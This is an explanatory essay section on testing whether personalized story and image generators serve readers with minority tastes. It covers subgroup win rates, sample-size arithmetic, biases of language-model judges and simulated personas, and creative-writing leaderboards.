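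The two kinds of product treat people who never set anything up quite differently. A chat assistant works immediately and answers in the general style its training produced, so a reader with unusual tastes has to know that the settings exist and be able to describe what they like. Midjourney made users rate images before they could use V7's test version or V8.1. They can turn personalization off afterwards to return to the default look, but on August 20, 2026, the company reported fixing a fault on its experimental site that had applied people's profiles even when personalization was off.

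## Testing whether minority readers are served

A developer who has tuned a new story model usually asks readers to compare its stories with an older model's, then reports how often the new model wins. A result of 56% looks like a modest improvement. But four fifths of readers may pick the new model 64% of the time while the rest pick it only 24% of the time:

0.8 × 64% + 0.2 × 24% = 56%

The smaller group prefers the old model by about three to one. Recruiting more readers only makes the 56% average more precise. That average can rise even while results for the smaller group get worse. If the next version wins 70% of comparisons in the larger group and 10% in the smaller one, its overall win rate is 58%.

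The odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report for writing quality imply that lay readers picked the prompted models' excerpts over the human writers' about 57% of the time, while MFA-trained writers did so about 27% of the time. If one in every 20 readers were such an expert, the models would win about 56% of comparisons overall, even though the experts usually preferred the human writing.

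### A test with new readers

A developer can look for such a loss in five steps:

1. Recruit readers who supplied no training judgments for either model.
2. Sort them into taste groups by their choices among other works, using one of the methods described earlier for inferring groups.
3. Ask each reader for a few prompts that he or she would really use, and give the same prompts to both models.
4. Show the two outputs in random order without saying which model wrote which. Ask the reader to pick one and to rate each out of ten.
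5. Report the win rate, its margin of error and the number of readers for every group, next to the overall figure.

The second step needs separate data because chance alone can make some readers look disappointed. If every reader chooses by coin flip in ten comparisons, 17% of them will pick the new model three times or fewer. A developer who then treats these readers as a group will find that they picked the new model only 26% of the time in those comparisons, even though their choices were random.

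Readers supply their own prompts because a reader's taste affects their choices only in the kind of writing it concerns. Someone who loves horror with unresolved endings may not care which of two birthday poems they get. But win rates may then differ between groups because their prompts differ, so it makes sense to add a few prompts that all readers share.

If the new model uses style profiles, each reader should set one up before the test, as an ordinary user would. Using profiles written by the developer would test the generator but not how well the setup process captures readers' preferences, which may be where much of the error occurs.

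### Three measures and what they leave out

The worst-group win rate is the lowest win rate in any group, 24% in the first example. It depends on the baseline, so an even split in a group can mean that both models suit it or that both write badly for it. It also covers only the groups the developer thought to define. The lowest of several noisy results also tends to be too low. If five groups each have a true win rate of 50% and each supply 50 comparisons, the lowest result will average about 42%.

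A second measure is the share of readers who rate at least one output highly, say 8 or more out of ten. This needs no baseline, but it rises with the number of outputs. If each output has a 10% chance of pleasing a reader, four outputs please 34% of readers and 20 outputs please 88%, so readers must see the same number of outputs from both models. The measure doesn't count the bad stories a reader read before finding a good one, and some people never give an 8. It is also an average over all readers, so a score of 80% can mean that everyone in the larger group found a story they rated highly and nobody in the smaller group did.

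The third measure compares the spread of outputs with the spread of tastes. The developer sorts outputs into kinds, such as strange and conventional endings, finds out which kind each reader prefers, and computes

mismatch = ½ · sum over kinds of |share of outputs − share of readers who prefer that kind|

A mismatch of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means no overlap. The score can show that a kind of story has nearly vanished, but it doesn't measure quality or track which reader gets which story.

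The table applies all three measures to stories P and S. As before, 40% of readers rate P 10 and the rest rate it 2, while everyone rates S 5, so no reader counts S as highly rated. The baseline always writes S. Each reader sees one output and makes no mistakes, and a tie counts as half a win. In the last row, the model writes the right mix of endings but writes the stories so badly that everyone rates them 1.

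| Generator | Worst-group win rate | Readers who rate an output 8 or more | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always S | 50% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Always P | 0% | 40% | 0.6 |
| P 40% of the time, at random | 30% | 16% | 0 |
| P for its admirers, S for the rest | 50% | 40% | 0 |
| Right mix of endings, badly written | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The fourth generator is the best, but on every measure at least one worse generator equals it. A developer therefore needs all three.

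The outcome in the last row is plausible. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried to get less predictable stories from a small model, Zephyr, by raising its sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. The stories became less predictable in 19 of 20 pairs. But when the two researchers read four pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the ordinary story every time. In one of the higher-temperature stories, a river appeared on a map, had not existed for centuries, and had then been erased from the map.

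Even the spread of outputs is hard to measure. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 25 models. For 79% of prompts, the average similarity between one model's answers was above 0.8, and metaphors for time seemed to fall into two clusters, rivers and weavers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes the two clusters. It also objects to the original baseline, answers to unrelated prompts, because any two answers to the same prompt will resemble each other. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison. For fiction, asking readers whether two stories feel like the same story is probably safer than relying on a similarity score.

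### How many readers it takes

Suppose the developer wants to detect a group whose win rate has fallen to 40%, where 50% would mean no preference. The usual formula gives

n = (1.96 · √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.4 × 0.6))² / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 194

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop to 40%. For one group, detecting a drop to 24% would take 27 comparisons, while a drop to 45% would take 783. A developer who tests five groups and wants to keep the risk of any false alarm at 5% needs about 290 comparisons from each to detect a drop to 40%.

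If every reader makes one comparison and the group is 5% of readers, a developer recruiting at random would need 194 / 0.05 = 3,880 people to expect 194 members of the group. That gives only about a 50% chance of finding 194 members. For a 95% chance, the developer would need roughly 4,350 people.

Targeted recruitment is cheaper. The developer can give thousands of people a one-minute screening test and invite only likely members to the full comparison, or it can recruit where such readers gather. If 40% of a horror magazine's subscribers belong to the group, 485 subscribers will include about 194 members. However, subscribers may be keener than other people with the same taste. When computing the overall win rate, the developer also has to weight each group by its share of all readers rather than its share of the recruits.

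Screening errors can hide a new model's losses among minority readers. Suppose members of a 5% group pick the new model 24% of the time, everyone else picks it 64% of the time, and the screening test classifies 90% of each correctly. Only 32% of the people it selects are then real members, because the other 95% of readers produce so many false positives. The selected readers pick the new model 51% of the time, which looks harmless. Requiring readers to also pass a second, independent test with the same accuracy raises the share of real members to 81% and lowers the measured win rate to 32%.

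Asking each reader for more comparisons also helps, but less than it seems to, because one reader's choices resemble each other. With m comparisons per reader and a correlation of ρ between them, the number of readers required is

readers = 194 · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

At ρ = 0.2, the test needs 194 readers if each makes one comparison, 55 if each makes ten (550 comparisons in all), and 44 if each makes thirty. It needs at least 39 readers however many comparisons each one makes.

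Chakrabarty and colleagues allowed for this by computing their margins of error from readers rather than single judgments. Their estimate that an expert picks the fine-tuned model's excerpt 58% of the time comes from 28 people and has a 95% interval of about 52% to 63%. The lay readers' figure of 70% comes from up to 516 people and has an interval of about 68% to 72%. The same caution applies to stories, because if 200 readers all judge one pair, the result shows what they think of that pair but is weak evidence about the two models.

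### Language models as judges

Because human readers are expensive, many developers have a language model judge the stories instead. In the first example, a judge that perfectly copied the larger group's taste would give a win rate of 64%, which is higher than the true average and hides the smaller group's 24%.

Model scores also follow the average human rating less closely on the answers that divide people most. *Artificial Hivemind* found this with all three kinds of score it tested, which came from 56 language models, six reward models and four model judges. It compared the scores with 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 votes on each of 500 pairs. Part of the drop may be statistical, because answers that divide people tend to have similar middling averages, which weakens any correlation. But even a score that followed the average perfectly would not show who disagreed.

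A judge may also favour a style. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a language model scored human and machine stories with no author named. The model's scores differed from people's on all 11 dimensions of creativity and strongly favoured the machine stories. Judges can still be useful. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) found that a model's novelty scores helped predict which passages experts preferred, but this result covers only one group's taste and doesn't justify using the same scores for everyone.

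The bias that would most hurt readers of strange fiction is a preference for predictable text. Tuning makes a model's own stories more predictable, and it could also make the model favor such stories when it acts as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through SFT and DPO. Every version wrote very short stories for ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

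The tuned models' stories were easier for an outside model to predict, by 7% to 9% per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr. But when the judges were asked which story was better, no tuned judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point. The data don't rule out an increase of up to about five points on the pairs that differed most.

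Asking which story was "more creative" caused a worse problem. As a basic check, each judge compared a story with the same words in random order. Both base models picked the intact story at least 88% of the time, but most tuned judges did no better than guessing and tended to pick whichever text came first. Zephyr's SFT version picked the scrambled text 87% of the time. When asked which story was "better", every judge passed this check, but none could reliably detect whether a story answered its prompt.

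This offers some reassurance about one bias in two small, old models. The experiment measured only the bias that tuning adds, and OLMo-2's base model already slightly preferred the predictable story. Each pair also compared stories from different training stages, so the researchers could not separate a preference for predictability from a preference for a particular stage. For developers, the scrambled-text check is easy to run and worth copying. So are showing every pair in both orders and controlling for length, because tuning strengthened most judges' preference for longer stories when they were asked about creativity.

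### Judges that play a reader

A developer might instead run one judge for each kind of reader, giving each a persona such as "You are a retired teacher who loves bleak science fiction". The evidence so far is discouraging, although little of it concerns fiction.

In *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026), Jiawei Chen of Netflix compared personas with the people they described. In one part of the study, viewers chose between two ways of breaking a subtitle across lines in each of 30 television frames. The viewers were hearing speakers of English, Polish and Spanish, and people who were deaf or hard of hearing. Three current models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, then chose between the same options, using personas that stated each viewer's age, gender, language, level of English and hearing.

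People differed widely and consistently. Some chose the break that keeps a phrase together 23% of the time, and others always chose it. The personas' choices varied 8 to 20 times less than people's with two of the models and did not vary at all with Opus. Models given a viewer's persona agreed with that viewer no more often than the same models without one.

Differences between groups also disappeared among the personas. All 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, compared with 14 of the 27 English viewers, but every persona preferred two lines. Across all the tasks, people showed seven group differences clear enough to test for fairly, and no model's personas reproduced any of them. The groups were small. The personas were also short, and richer descriptions might do better.

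Other recent studies report similar results. In *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026), adding personas moved a model's answers about charts further from people's, and its ratings of visual appeal were 0.6 to 1.4 points too high on a seven-point scale. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that personas with no features gave nearly the same preferences as detailed ones, so the details apparently had little effect.

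A reader's own past choices are much more useful. When Chen showed the models ten of a viewer's choices, they agreed with the viewer on 72% to 76% of the other 20 frames. A simple statistical predictor given the same ten choices was right on 74%, and the examples worked equally well without the persona. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) similarly proposes building a judge for each evaluator from past judgments, records of how the person used the interface and the reasons they gave afterwards.

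The best result for individual taste comes from a study of photograph ratings. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, had 30 people in their twenties each rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5. A language model also interviewed them about their tastes. The system used each person's interview and 255 of their ratings to predict the other 45, with an average error of 0.549 points. It predicted the ratings more accurately than other participants who had studied the same material, and its error was smaller than the difference between a person's first and second ratings of the same photograph.

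The last comparison makes the system look better than it is. If a person's ratings vary randomly around a steady taste, two ratings of the same item typically differ by about 41% more than one rating differs from a perfect prediction, because both ratings vary. The interview also contributed little, since an ordinary image network trained on the same person's ratings had an error of 0.561. Most of the accuracy came from 255 ratings, more than anyone is likely to supply for short stories.

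More context doesn't guarantee success either. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four judges had the research papers that real users had chosen, the users' highlights and six worked examples. Their predictions of whether those users would like parts of a personalized research report were no more accurate than always guessing the more common answer.

Chen recommends that, before trusting simulated readers, a developer compare them with real members of each group, including on individual works, and with a simple rule based on the same facts. It also helps to know how well one person's judgment predicts another's. *LitArc-Bench* (2026), which follows readers' emotions through Chinese literary texts, keeps every reader's responses for this purpose and compares each reader with the rest. A simulated reader that matches a group's members as well as they match each other could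 replace some of them, but the developer needs real members to test this.

### The Visual Personalization Turing Test

*Visual Personalization Turing Test*, presented by Abdal, Burgess and colleagues at the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026, describes a test for personalized images that relies on simulated users from the start. A model passes if a person or a calibrated machine judge can't tell its output from something a given user might plausibly create or share.

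The team, from Snap Research and Stanford, had a language model invent about 10,000 users from short public descriptions of imaginary people. Each user has a background, a list of visual elements such as lighting and clothing, and 30 captions for pictures they might post. The team turned about 1,000 of these users' captions into image galleries. It also built a system that finds the captions most relevant to a request and adds visual elements from them to the prompt.

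An automatic score then rates the new prompt without using an image. In the version the team checked against people, it averages the prompt's similarity to the user's description, to the captions as a whole and to the nearest cluster of captions. A fuller version also rewards prompts that don't copy a caption.

For the human check, 20 annotators gave about 6,000 ratings from 0 to 5 for how well images suited an invented user. The rank correlation between their ratings and the automatic score was 0.68 overall, 0.78 for new images and about 0.5 for edits to existing ones. The annotators gave the team's system an average of 3.34, compared with 2.51 when the prompt used only the user's description and 1.64 when it used nothing personal. It won 62.0% of the time, against 16.0% for the description alone. (The supplement to *Visual Personalization Turing Test* gives 54.6% and 19.2% for this human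 comparison, but in the main paper those are the machine judge's figures.)

Annotators checked the score only as a measure of fit to a fictional profile. None were asked which picture they would like to have. They agreed with one another fairly well, as expected when the task is to match a picture to a gallery and personal taste hardly matters. The score also favours the team's system by design, because the system takes its phrases from the captions that the score compares with the result.

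The invented users are the main weakness for minority tastes. A model's idea of someone with unusual taste may be a stereotype, and an image that fits the stereotype would score well. Abdal and colleagues acknowledge that their users inherit the biases of a single family of models. They suggest that real people could opt in with their own pictures. Those people could then say whether they like the results, which is different from whether they might have posted them.

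### What leaderboards could detect

Public leaderboards of creative writing generally give each model one score. Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench*, in which professional writers judge creative, business and everyday writing, ranks Claude Fable 5 first with 1118 points (±21) and Gemini 3.6 Flash second with 1075. If the points follow the usual Elo scale from chess, a lead of 43 means that Claude wins 56% of comparisons, the figure from the start of this section. That rate is equally consistent with a fifth of the writers preferring Gemini by three to one.

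Surge AI criticizes LMArena, a site where anyone can vote between two models' answers, because voters often spend only a few seconds on each pair. It mentions stories with continuity errors, such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. Careful judges will catch more of these errors, but replacing casual readers with professional writers also changes whose taste counts. A leaderboard that gave both groups the same time to read and reported their votes separately could distinguish the effect of care from the effect of taste.

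Two other leaderboards use language models instead of human readers as judges. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* lists grades from a panel of language models for short stories that must include ten assigned elements. Epoch has frozen the list because the benchmark's newer ratings depend on which other models are in the pool, so a model's rating can change when its stories haven't. LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3* describes a benchmark of the same name, in which a language model judges three runs of each of 32 prompts. If somebody sorted the stories by kind, either benchmark could show that models have stopped writing a certain kind of story, but it couldn't show that the readers who liked those stories are worse off.

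Public votes come closest to providing this test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* covers 128,287 votes between pairs of models, each a win, a loss or a tie. It organizes the votes by model pair rather than by voter, and different pairs almost never receive the same prompt. If each voter had an anonymous ID, researchers could group people by their choices on half of the prompts and compute win rates for each group on the other half. If the voting site also showed every regular voter the same dozen pairs of stories, researchers could group voters by their judgments of the same works.
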